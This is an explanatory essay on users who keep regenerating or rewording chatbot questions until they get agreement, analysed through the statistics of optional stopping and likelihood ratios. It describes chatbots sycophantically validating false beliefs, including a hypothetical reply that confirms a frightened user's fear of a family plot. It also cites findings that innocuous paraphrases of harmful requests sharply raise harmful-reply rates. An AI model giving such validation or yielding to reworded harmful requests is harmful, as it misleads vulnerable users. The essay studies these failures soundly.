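# Asking a Chatbot Until It Agrees: Optional Stopping and the Limits of Per-Response Safety Rates

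## How a chatbot's answers vary and how users ask again

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time and choose each piece partly by chance. Asking the same question again can therefore produce a different answer, and a person who dislikes one answer can keep asking until they get one they like. Statisticians worry about a related habit among researchers called optional stopping, which means looking at the data collected so far to decide whether to collect more.

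In a hypothetical case, a frightened user tells a chatbot that their relatives fall silent whenever they walk into the kitchen, and asks whether the family is plotting against them. The chatbot offers ordinary explanations for the silences, does not confirm a plot, and suggests talking to a trusted friend or a doctor. The user asks again and gets much the same answer. Several tries later, the chatbot replies that the silences do fit a plan and that the user is right to be on guard, and the user stops asking.

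### Why the same question brings different answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. Foster (2026) explains its effect in *Do Language Models Mix?*, a study of whether models can randomise their choices in games. A temperature below one makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

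A token with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. Suppose the reply to the frightened user has reached the words "What you describe", and the candidates for the next word are "could" at 90%, "sounds" at 9% and "confirms" at 1%. The probability of "confirms" drops to about 0.01% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 7% at a temperature of 2. One unlucky word matters because every later word depends on it, and a sentence that starts with "What you describe confirms" is hard to finish in a reassuring way.

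A chatbot's answers often vary even at a temperature of zero, which in theory should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers asked one large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed. The variation came from the load on the server, which affects how many users' requests are processed together in a batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers, and because of rounding, a different order gives a very slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks.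 After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

A company could offer a chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same input, but few users or developers have that choice today. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to anything but the default.

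A chatbot's answers to the same request can vary in substance as well as wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this with 876 harmful requests and four open models, all small by current standards. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, and another language model, the judge, labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests received more than one label over the five tries, depending on the model. At temperature zero the range was 4.9% to 12.0%, and some of that variation came from inconsistency in the judge.

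The amount of variation differed greatly by topic. Answers to requests for copyrighted text changed constantly, while answers to the 15 prompts about self-harm hardly changed. Larsen also found that answers were a little more stable when the prompt contained obviously dangerous words. A question about relatives in a kitchen contains no such word, which is a weak reason to expect its answers to vary more.

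For some questions, though, asking again is pointless because the chatbot will almost certainly give the same answer. In one of Foster's games, the payoffs gave the player no reason to prefer either of two options. The model Gemma 4 31B, running at temperature 1 and reasoning before it answered, picked whichever option was listed first in all 1,440 replies, so swapping the order of the options changed its answer every time.

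### Four ways of asking again

A persistent user is someone who asks again after an unwelcome answer, whatever their motive. They can regenerate the reply, reword the question or push back in the same conversation, start a new conversation, or switch to another model. How far any statistical comparison applies depends on which method they use, because each gives the model different input.

| Way of asking again | Random draw | Wording | Context | Model | Can it work without randomness? |
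|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerating | New | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Rewording or pushing back | New | New | Longer, with the earlier answer in it | Same | Yes |
| New conversation | New | Same or new | Empty, apart from stored memory | Same | Yes, if wording or context differs |
| Another model | New | Usually the same | Kept or lost, depending on the product | New | Yes |

**Regenerating.** Amazon Web Services' guide for designers, Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), distinguishes using a regenerate button from typing "try again". The button resends exactly the same input and samples a new reply, which is resampling in the strict sense. The rejected reply doesn't affect the new one because it is no longer part of the input. Typing "try again" isn't strict resampling because it adds a new prompt, which the model reads along with everything before it.

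In real products, retrying can change more than the random draw. The menu described in Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* lists "Try Again" next to "Add Details" and "More Concise", and the last two also change the request. GitHub (2025) lets Copilot users use the retry button to send the same prompt and history to a different model. Products also differ in what happens to the old answer. In Gemini, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, arrows below the reply let the user move between versions, so the careful answer about the family would still be available. In a forum thread, ZhurinovBeket's *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a ChatGPT user complained that the earlier answer was permanently lost.

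When a user rewords a question or pushes back, the chatbot responds to different wording and a longer conversation. The frightened user might write "I am convinced they are planning something" or "You don't know my family". Such pushback is common. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice on their own lives, and found pushback in 21% of those about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

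Wording alone can change a chatbot's answer substantially. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave three models the same content as either a question or an assertion, and used judge models to score how far each reply told the user what they seemed to want to hear. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. The prompts were synthetic and each stood alone, so the experiment didn't test the effects of a long conversation. Scores were lower on medical and mental-health topics than on hobbies, but phrasing affected them too.

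Rewording a harmful request can raise the chance of getting a harmful reply far more than resending it unchanged. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests, had a language model paraphrase each one 25 times with no attempt at trickery, and estimated the chance of a harmful reply to every version. A request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had roughly a one in eight million chance of getting a harmful reply from the model Llama 3.1 8B. The worst of its 25 paraphrases, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", had a 28% chance. Someone who happened on that paraphrase would need about four tries to get a harmful reply, while someone pressing regenerate on the original would almost certainly give up first.

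**Starting a new conversation** clears the context, including the careful answer and anything the user said that prompted it. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, analysed Reddit posts and found people doing this deliberately. One user who wanted a frank opinion of a book asked from a partner's account, because ChatGPT had stored nothing about the project there. If the new conversation opens with the same words as the old one and the service carries over no memory, the model receives the same input as before, so starting again is equivalent to regenerating the answer. But people rarely retype a question exactly, and a frightened user may leave out the detail that made the first reply cautious.

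**Switching to another model.** Each model has its own probability of giving a particular answer. The institute's experiment found GPT-4o much more likely to agree than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so switching models can produce a yes that many redraws on the old one would not, but it can also produce a no. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes Reddit users who left ChatGPT because they wanted more criticism.

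Removing all randomness from a chatbot would protect less than it appears to. Pressing regenerate would always return the same careful answer, but a persistent user could still look for a different one by rephrasing the question, changing the context or switching models, because a fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs.

### Agreement, harm and how to count it

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear instead of what is true or useful. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot that calls an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". Much of it is only irritating, such as praise for an ordinary question.

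Harmful validation is a narrower category, covering replies that endorse a false belief or a dangerous plan in a way that could hurt the person asking. A Reddit user in Noshin and Sultana's study told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. The chatbot called the user's feelings completely justified and said the colleague had been disrespectful. The user later decided they had read too much into things, and that acting on the reply would have turned an imaginary quarrel into a real one. The last reply in the kitchen case is also harmful validation, with more at stake. Sycophancy is one cause of such replies, but a model can also endorse a false belief by mistake or by chance.

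Developers and researchers often measure safety by a per-response failure rate, the share of individual replies judged harmful. If graders read 1,000 replies from one afternoon and judge ten of them harmful, the rate is 1%, whether ten people received one harmful reply each or one person received all ten. In Larsen's most detailed analysis of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found full compliance in 5.9% of replies, yet 32% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 tries. Some published percentages count conversations instead of replies. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of its guidance conversations, and one conversation may contain dozens of replies.

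A persistent user faces a cumulative risk, which is the chance of receiving at least one harmful reply over all their attempts. This risk depends on both the chance that each reply is harmful and how many times the user asks.

### Good reasons to ask again

Most people who repeat a question do so for innocent reasons. A reply may be vague, miss the point or stop halfway. In *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages*, OpenAI advises people to regenerate the response or open a new chat when a response hangs. A model may also refuse by mistake, as when a carer asks what dose of a medicine is dangerous in order to keep someone safe. Asking twice is also a sensible way to test reliability. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answers about dental care, medicine and car trouble, and concluded that its answers couldn't be trusted. According to the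 same study, Anthropic recommends rephrasing questions, checking other sources and opening new conversations to counter sycophancy.

Asking again is one of the few ways users can check a chatbot's answers, and a safeguard that simply blocked repetition would take it away. Frightened users ask again just as careful ones do, perhaps out of reassurance seeking, the habit of asking repeatedly for confirmation to relieve anxiety, but they use the answers differently. If the chatbot found no sign of a plot in four replies out of five, a user learns something by comparing all five, but not by discarding those four and keeping the fifth.

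When a chatbot's per-response failure rate is low, how likely is a persistent user to still get harmful validation, and how well does optional stopping describe how this happens? Which safeguards could lower that chance by acting on whole conversations and on users rather than on single replies?

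## Optional stopping in statistics and how far a persistent user fits it

A researcher testing a useless drug will sometimes get an encouraging result by luck. To guard against this, researchers calculate a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one they got. They usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. A researcher who fixes the amount of data in advance and tests once therefore has a 5% chance of getting a significant result when the drug does nothing.

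### Testing after every batch

That guarantee fails if the researcher tests after each batch of data and keeps collecting more until the result is significant. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, describes scientists who do this. When their first results are not quite significant, they run a few more experiments and test again, until they get a significant result or give up. They were surprised when Ludbrook objected.

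The statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out in 1969 how quickly false alarms build up. The middle column below gives the chance of at least one false alarm when a researcher tests the whole accumulated sample at each look and the data follow a bell curve. The figures come from Ludbrook and from lecture slides by Zhang. The right-hand column gives the same chance when the researcher throws away the old data and tests only the new batch each time, which is 1 − 0.95^k for k tests.

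| Number of tests | Whole sample each time | New batch only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |

The middle column rises more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. The test after the tenth batch, for example, includes all nine batches from the previous test.

With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is eventually certain in both columns. Suppose the researcher who keeps the old data tests after 100 patients and again after 10,000. The first 100 are only 1% of the larger sample, so the second test is almost independent of the first and has its own chance of about 5% of a false alarm. A test after a million patients is almost independent of both. The researcher can keep adding such tests until one gives a false alarm, but each needs a hundred times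 as much data as the last.

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, reached the same conclusion from the law of the iterated logarithm. If someone adds up n random measurements whose true average is zero, the total typically strays from zero by about √n. The significance test gives a false alarm when the total exceeds a fixed multiple of √n. But the largest deviations grow slightly faster, in proportion to √(n log log n), so they eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n. Robbins noted that an unscrupulous experimenter could use this to deceive an unwary statistician, and that the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person.

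Researchers can validly test data as they collect them if their method allows for the repeated looks. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which an inspector examines items one at a time and may accept or reject the whole lot at any stage. According to Ludbrook, Wald could publish the method only after the war because it was a secret way of testing munitions economically. The inspector sets one limit for accepting and another for rejecting beforehand, far enough apart to allow for the repeated looks. Researchers can also demand stronger evidence at each look. For ten looks, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% brings the overall error rate back to 5%. Later methods control the error rate however often someone looks.

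### The dispute over stopping rules

Statisticians agree on this arithmetic but disagree about what it means for someone reading the finished data. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) gives an example in which two researchers test whether half the fruit flies in a population have white eyes and half have red. Each catches nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones, but one had planned to catch 12 flies and the other to stop at the third red-eyed fly. The p-value is about 7% for the first researcher and 3% for the second, so only the second has a significant result, although their data are the same.

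Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would go wrong in repeated use, accept this difference because the two plans could have produced different sets of flies. A p-value depends on results that might have occurred as well as those that did.

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, consider it absurd that a result's significance should depend on whether the scientist would have collected more data. They imagine a scientist who brings a statistician 100 measurements whose average is two standard errors from zero, just enough for significance. If the scientist would have taken another 100 measurements had the result not been significant, the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors and the result is no longer significant. Later in the story, the verdict on a larger sample depends on whether the scientist would have had the money to continue, so the scientist asks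 the funder to refuse the next grant.

Their alternative is the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. If a share θ of the flies have white eyes, the probability of nine white and three red is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. Comparing two values of θ means dividing one probability by the other, which cancels the 220 or 55. The stopping rule therefore makes no difference to the evidence. *The Likelihood Principle* calls this consequence the stopping rule principle, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces it to papers by George Barnard from 1947 and 1949.

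Bayesians generally accept the principle. They give each hypothesis a starting probability (a prior) and update it with the likelihood. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage argued in 1963 that experimenters may collect data until they have proved their point or run out of time, money or patience.

Armitage objected to this in a discussion published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962). If someone deliberately stopped once the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He asked whether a determined experimenter could mislead a Bayesian as surely as a frequentist.

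Savage replied that this was as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine, and gave an example. An urn contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants people to believe in the mostly red urn draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, planning to stop when the data favour that urn by more than ten to one. Each red ball multiplies the odds by three and each black ball divides them by three, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is really mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is only 1 in 27.

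A similar limit applies to Bayesians more generally. Someone who gives a theory a probability of 10% should see at most a one-in-nine chance that the evidence will ever bring them to 90%. If they saw a higher chance, their expected future probability would be above 10%, and they should have started higher. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published a general result of this kind in 1996. In Fletcher's version, the chance that data will ever multiply a theory's probability by k is at most 1/k. This requires a countably additive prior, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up in the ordinary way.

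Some common Bayesian methods do not meet that condition. One popular prior spreads belief evenly over all real numbers. Berger and Wolpert acknowledge that an experimenter using it can keep sampling until a 95% interval excludes zero, even when the true value is zero. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reports further problems with default priors, which statisticians use for convenience rather than to express anyone's beliefs.

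The limit also gives little protection when the experimenter accepts weak evidence. In another of Fletcher's examples, either 50% or 60% of the flies in a population have white eyes. The researcher stops as soon as the data favour 60% at all, which happens when white eyes first outnumber red, or after seven flies. If the truth is 50%, the researcher still ends with evidence for 60% about 73% of the time. A Bayesian can answer that the researcher should treat this evidence as slight. Fletcher holds that an experiment that misleads this often should count for less than a more reliable one with the same data.

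### Comparing the experimenter and the user

A persistent user resembles the experimenter in the way the search begins and differs in how it ends.

| Feature | Experimenter who stops at significance | User who stops at agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when to stop | The experimenter | The user |
| What they have seen by then | All results so far | All replies so far |
| Preferred outcome | Usually a significant effect | A yes |
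| What ends the search | A running total passes a threshold | One reply |
| Earlier results | Remain in the total | The user may ignore or delete them |
| The question | Should stay fixed | May change at every attempt |
| The source of the data | Does not respond to the experimenter's hopes | Responds to wording and earlier messages |
| When a wrong result can do harm | Once someone relies on it | As soon as the user reads it |

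In both cases, the person who wants a particular result also controls how many chances there are to get it. The user's chances add up faster because each click of regenerate gives a fresh one, while the experimenter needs a hundred times as much data for each nearly fresh chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply has a 5% chance of telling the frightened user that the family is plotting, and that the user only presses regenerate, so the odds never change. The chance of at least one such reply in ten is then 40% (right-hand column of the first table), compared with 19% for the experimenter who retests a growing sample.

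Savage's argument does not protect this user, because a single yes is enough to end the search. It would protect a user who weighed the yeses against the noes. By the same calculation as for the urn, someone who believed in the plot only once the yeses outnumbered the noes by three would have a 1 in 6,859 chance of ever reaching that point. The chance that the yeses would ever outnumber the noes at all is only 1 in 19.

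Persistence on this scale can leave the per-response failure rate unchanged. Under Wald's equation, the expected number of yeses equals the chance of a yes multiplied by the expected number of replies, whatever rule the user follows for stopping. This holds if the chance of a yes stays the same for every reply, the rule relies only on replies already seen, and the expected number of replies is finite. For example, if the chance of a yes is 5% and 1,000 users each ask until they get one, they will receive about 20,000 replies, including 1,000 yeses. The failure rate is still about 5%, although every user got a yes.

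Calculating a rate for each user and then averaging those rates overstates how often the model agrees. Berger and Wolpert consider an experimenter who stops if the first result is a success and otherwise takes exactly one more. If the true success rate is θ, the average share of successes is θ + ½θ(1 − θ), which is 7.4% when the true rate is 5%. If users instead continue until the first yes, the average share of yeses per user is about 16%, roughly three times the true rate.

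Users often throw away the replies they dislike, which neither side in the dispute over optional stopping would defend. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter "cannot fool someone" by hiding the stopping rule if the reader uses a Bayes factor, a measure of how far the data shift the odds between two hypotheses. But that reader has all the data, whereas a user who shows a friend only the final yes has hidden most of the data as well as the stopping rule.

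Rewording the question takes the user further from the classical problem. The stopping rule principle can still apply when conditions change, and in a passage reproduced in *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Edwards, Lindman and Savage apply it even to observations that are neither independent nor identically distributed. But using it requires knowing how likely each observation was, and nobody knows how likely a yes was for each new wording. In the classical problem, the researcher's hopes also don't affect the observations, whereas a user's new wording may make a yes more likely, as the AI Security Institute found when it replaced questions with assertions.

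Rewording may even change the question. A user who asks "Could silence be a sign that people are hiding something?" can easily mistake a yes for a yes to "Are they plotting against me?" Berger and Wolpert describe a similar change in a medical experiment. The treatment group did not differ significantly from the controls, even at the lenient 10% level, so the experimenter merged the controls with a second treatment group, and the difference became significant at the 2% level. A correction for the number of looks would not have dealt with this, because the experimenter had changed the comparison instead of collecting more patients.

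Statistical corrections are also of limited use if the first yes causes the harm. Other researchers may catch a false positive about a drug by repeating the experiment before any patient takes the drug. The frightened user, however, could read one reply and confront the family within minutes. Properly counting the earlier noes the next day would correct the belief, but the quarrel would already have happened.

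### Users who stop for other reasons

Berger and Wolpert's example of harmless stopping is an experimenter who quits to have dinner. A user who questions a chatbot on the bus and stops when the bus arrives is similar. The replies do not affect when this user stops, so the share of yeses is a fair estimate of how often the model says yes. But the user still reads every reply, and if there is time for ten, the chance of seeing at least one yes is 40%, the same as for someone who stops at the first yes or after ten replies.

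A user who decides beforehand to ask exactly five times is not practising optional stopping, and has a 23% chance of getting at least one yes. A user who asks up to five times but stops at the first yes has the same chance. The risk comes from continuing after a no, so stopping at the first yes does not increase it. Stopping does determine what the user reads last, since someone who completes all five attempts may see more careful replies after the harmful one. But if that person then keeps only their favourite reply, they are reporting selectively, and fixing the number of attempts does not prevent that.

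A user who asks again because the first answer was wrong is harder to classify. Someone who asks a chatbot to solve an equation can check the solution by substituting it back, and can keep asking until one works. This user also sees each result before deciding whether to continue, prefers one outcome and stops when it appears, but persistence makes the final answer more reliable. The decision to stop depends on a check outside the replies, so it is evidence that the last answer is right. Statisticians call such a stopping rule informative, and Berger and Wolpert exclude informative rules from their principle.

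The frightened user may feel equally sure that the first answer was wrong but has no such check. A company that sees only the messages may be unable to tell the two apart. Savage recalled that Barnard's first argument for ignoring stopping rules was that an experimenter's intention is "locked up inside his head", and a user's intention is no easier to see.

A company can plan for persistent users without settling the dispute over evidence, because deciding how its model should answer people who choose when to stop is a question of design. Fletcher notes that both sides consider an experiment's reliability important at the design stage. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) argues that stopping rules can matter even to a Bayesian if the decision-maker's policy influences how other people stop, in ways that go against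 the decision-maker's interests. The company can therefore adopt the practice of counting how many chances a user gets and, following Wald, set limits before the results come in. But the percentages for accumulating samples don't apply here, and the company needs new estimates of the odds once users reword their questions.

In the debate with Savage, Barnard imagined a researcher determined to continue until a test of extrasensory perception gave a one in ten thousand result. Barnard said one should then look at how long the result took to obtain. This is the most useful idea for judging a yes that has already arrived, because a user who always stops at the first yes will always have exactly one yes to show, and only the number of noes before it varies.

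## What an agreement is worth after asking until it came

A yes from a chatbot supports a claim only if the chatbot is more likely to say yes when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the probability of a yes if the claim is true divided by the probability of a yes if it is false. Someone who keeps asking until they get a yes pushes both probabilities towards 100%, so the ratio falls towards 1, the value at which a yes leaves the odds on the claim unchanged. A friend who hears only that the chatbot agreed in the end therefore learns almost nothing about whether the claim is true.

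### How earlier refusals change the odds

Suppose a chatbot says yes to a true claim 90% of the time and to a false one 5% of the time, and each reply is independent of the others. A "no" is any reply that does not endorse the claim. The last column of the table is for a user who initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true.

| First yes on attempt | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Odds from all the replies | Probability of the claim, starting from 10% |
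|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 18 to 1 for | 67% |
| 2 | 9% | 4.75% | 1.9 to 1 for | 17% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 5 to 1 against | 2% |
| 4 | 0.09% | 4.3% | 48 to 1 against | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.009% | 4.1% | 450 to 1 against | 0.02% |

The chatbot says no to a false claim 95% of the time and to a true one only 10% of the time, so each no divides the odds that the claim is true by 9.5. Two refusals are enough to outweigh the yes that follows them. By the likelihood principle, the odds are the same whether the user planned to ask three times or to keep asking until the chatbot agreed.

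A user who remembers every refusal can find the right answer in the table, but one who keeps only the last reply will always use the first row. If 100 of 1,000 such users have a true claim, all 1,000 eventually get a yes and end up 67% confident, although only 10% are right. That confidence is justified for the 135 who got a yes on the first attempt, since 90 of them have a true claim, but only 10 of the other 865 do.

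Users who forget how many refusals they got can also avoid this mistake, as long as they remember that they would have kept asking. If they were prepared to ask up to five times, eventually getting a yes favours the claim by 4.4 to 1 instead of 18 to 1, and if they were prepared to ask up to 50 times, by 1.1 to 1.

### Counting every reply

The user could instead decide beforehand to ask five times and count all the replies. If the claim is false, the chance of at least one yes is 23%, but the chance of three or more is only about 0.1%. If the claim is true, the chance of three or more is 99%. A majority of yeses therefore favours the claim by more than 800 to 1. Exactly one yes in five counts against the claim by 450 to 1. The same odds apply when a user who stops at the first yes gets it on the fifth attempt, because that user has also seen one yes and four noes.

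The number need not be fixed, provided that the user counts everything. Developers who want more accurate answers often have a model answer several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, work out when a program can stop sampling. It stops once it is sure enough, say 99%, that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. When only two answers are possible, it waits for one to lead the other by

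log((1 − δ)/δ) ÷ log(p/(1 − p)), rounded up,

where p is the share of replies that give the model's usual answer and δ is the acceptable chance of error. For 99% certainty, a lead of two is enough if the model gives its usual answer 95% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the program needs a lead of twelve.

This is also optional stopping, but the user counts every reply and stops as readily for a no as for a yes. In the example above, a user who asked until either answer led by two would accept a false claim about 0.3% of the time and need only 2.2 replies on average.

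Counting repeated replies carefully can identify the model's usual answer, but that answer may be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested several stopping rules on recorded replies from three older models, including GPT-4o mini. The most cautious rule, an earlier method used for comparison, needed 8 to 12 replies on average to reach 99% certainty about the usual answer on a set of commonsense questions. It identified that answer almost every time, but the answer was correct for only 86% to 90% of the questions. In about 6% of cases, the correct answer was the model's second most common.

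### When replies share the same errors

The calculations so far assume that replies are independent, but a model's replies all come from the same training, and a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to repeat the same error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight open models answer 1,171 problems eight times each and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The main comparison used two models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning. On hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers matched 61% to 65% of the time without reasoning and 74% to 77% with it. Errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would have matched only a third of the time.

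Asking repeatedly can be just as uninformative when a model judges what a person wants. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a study of language models that vote on people's behalf, ran each model five times per voter. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using the majority vote from five runs instead of a single run did not detectably improve representation for the worst-represented group of voters.

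Under a standard formula, N correlated replies are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies it to mathematics competitions, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, a million attempts would be worth only 3.3.

Shared errors change the user's odds, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chatbot always says yes to 85% of true claims, never says yes to 5%, and says yes half the time it is asked about each of the other 10%. Among false claims, it always says yes to 2%, never to 92%, and half the time to each of the other 6%. A single reply is then exactly as reliable as before, with a yes for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, but asking repeatedly gives quite different results.

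| The user accepts the claim after | False claims accepted if replies are independent | False claims accepted if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One yes to one question | 5% | 5% |
| At least one yes in five | 23% | 8% |
| A majority of yeses in five | 0.1% | 5% |

When replies share errors, counting five of them protects the user no better than reading one. The noes are also less informative. A yes after at least one no favours the claim by 1.7 to 1, however many noes there were, because the sequence shows only that the chatbot wavers over this claim. That is weak evidence for the claim, whereas in the first table a yes on the third attempt or later counted against it.

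The example also shows that a yes obtained by persistence can still be evidence for a claim. With unlimited attempts, this user would get a yes for 95% of true claims and only 8% of false ones, so an eventual yes would favour the claim by 12 to 1. Persistence makes a yes worthless only where it can produce a yes to a false claim. Regenerating the response may never do so if the model firmly rejects the claim, but rewording the request might, as the paraphrased request about xenophobia in Angell and colleagues' study showed.

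Unanimous agreement can be misleading too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when at least 80% of the older model GPT-4.1's replies to a question on a hard science test agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains why asking more often can make the result worse. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, a single reply may still be right by luck, but a vote over enough replies will almost always pick the wrong answer. According to Althoubi, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model in that study and 66% for another.

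Asking different models helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models judging other models' answers were worth only about 3.5 independent judges, because they shared errors. Choosing judges from different model families or varying the style of their prompts did not remove the problem. The same yes from ten chatbots is stronger evidence than a single yes, but much weaker than ten independent opinions.

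### Why people stop at welcome answers

People stopped early at answers they liked long before chatbots existed. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told volunteers that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts that people told that green meant healthy waited much longer for the strip to turn green than people told that green meant ill. In another experiment, volunteers judged a student's intelligence from a series of unflattering cards. Those who liked the student kept turning cards over, apparently hoping for something good, while those who disliked the student soon stopped.

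A patient may also doubt a frightening diagnosis because the disease is rare, which is a good reason to seek a second opinion. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, designed a game that separated what people wanted from what was likely. Their 84 participants watched telephones and televisions pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a telephone factory or a television factory. Each factory sometimes made the other product. Participants could watch for as long as they liked and earned points for being right. Each had also "invested" in one kind of factory and received a bonus whenever they were in it, whatever they answered, so wishful answers earned nothing extra.

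The participants still reached the welcome conclusion after fewer items, and with a smaller share of items in its favour. They mistook 31% of unwelcome factories for welcome ones and 25% of welcome factories for unwelcome ones. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same pattern. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed it partly to a small initial bias towards the welcome answer, which further evidence could overcome. They also found that participants gave welcome evidence more weight, a bias that can grow as people see more. But the participants were far more careful than a user who stops at the first yes, because unwelcome items still moved them towards the unwelcome answer.

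It is less clear how this applies to the frightened user from the kitchen example, for whom a family plot would be terrible news. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* used the same factory game and made some participants feel threatened. It reports that they needed weaker evidence than the others to conclude that they were in the bad factory, and about the same evidence to conclude they were in the good one. Fear could therefore make a user quicker to accept that the family is plotting, even if the user badly wants it to be untrue.

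Deciding in advance what to look at may help. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that people who had made a choice in a perceptual task then gathered more information about the option they had chosen, especially if they were confident. The bias disappeared when the experimenters controlled what the participants saw. These experiments did not involve chatbots, but they give some reason to think that a user would judge five planned replies more fairly than replies gathered one at a time.

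### Influence over someone who has seen every reply

Remembering every refusal protects a user's beliefs, but it does not remove the advantage of whoever decides when to stop. The economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo analysed this advantage in *Influence through ignorance* (2007). In the working version, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), a leader gathers evidence at no cost, and a second person, who wants to act on the truth, sees all of it. The leader wants that person to take a particular action, whatever the truth is, and has only the advantage of deciding when to stop gathering evidence. A committee chair has the same power when choosing whether to prolong a discussion or call a vote.

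Suppose the second person starts at 50% and will act once the claim seems at least two-thirds likely. The leader stops as soon as the probability reaches two-thirds, and otherwise continues until the claim is almost certainly false. The probability always reaches two-thirds eventually if the claim is true, and does so half the time if it is false. Half is the most that a limit like Savage's allows, because going from even odds to two to one doubles the odds. The second person's beliefs are accurate, since two-thirds of the claims they act on are true. But they act on half of the false claims, and they would have acted on almost none if they had controlled the evidence themselves.

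A user who chose when to end the conversation has the same kind of influence over a relative, even if the user shows the relative all of it, including the refusals. Brocas and Carrillo found that the leader's influence shrinks as it becomes easier for the other person to gather evidence, and vanishes when doing so takes no effort. A news release from USC, the researchers' university, adds that competition between sources also weakens the effect. The relative can easily question a chatbot too, but one that makes the same errors would be a poor check.

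### When the chatbot selects the evidence

So far the user has done the selecting, by rejecting replies that disagree and keeping one that agrees. A sycophantic chatbot can do the selecting instead, by offering only evidence that fits what the user has just said. The user may then be misled even if they remember every reply, because there were no disagreements to count.

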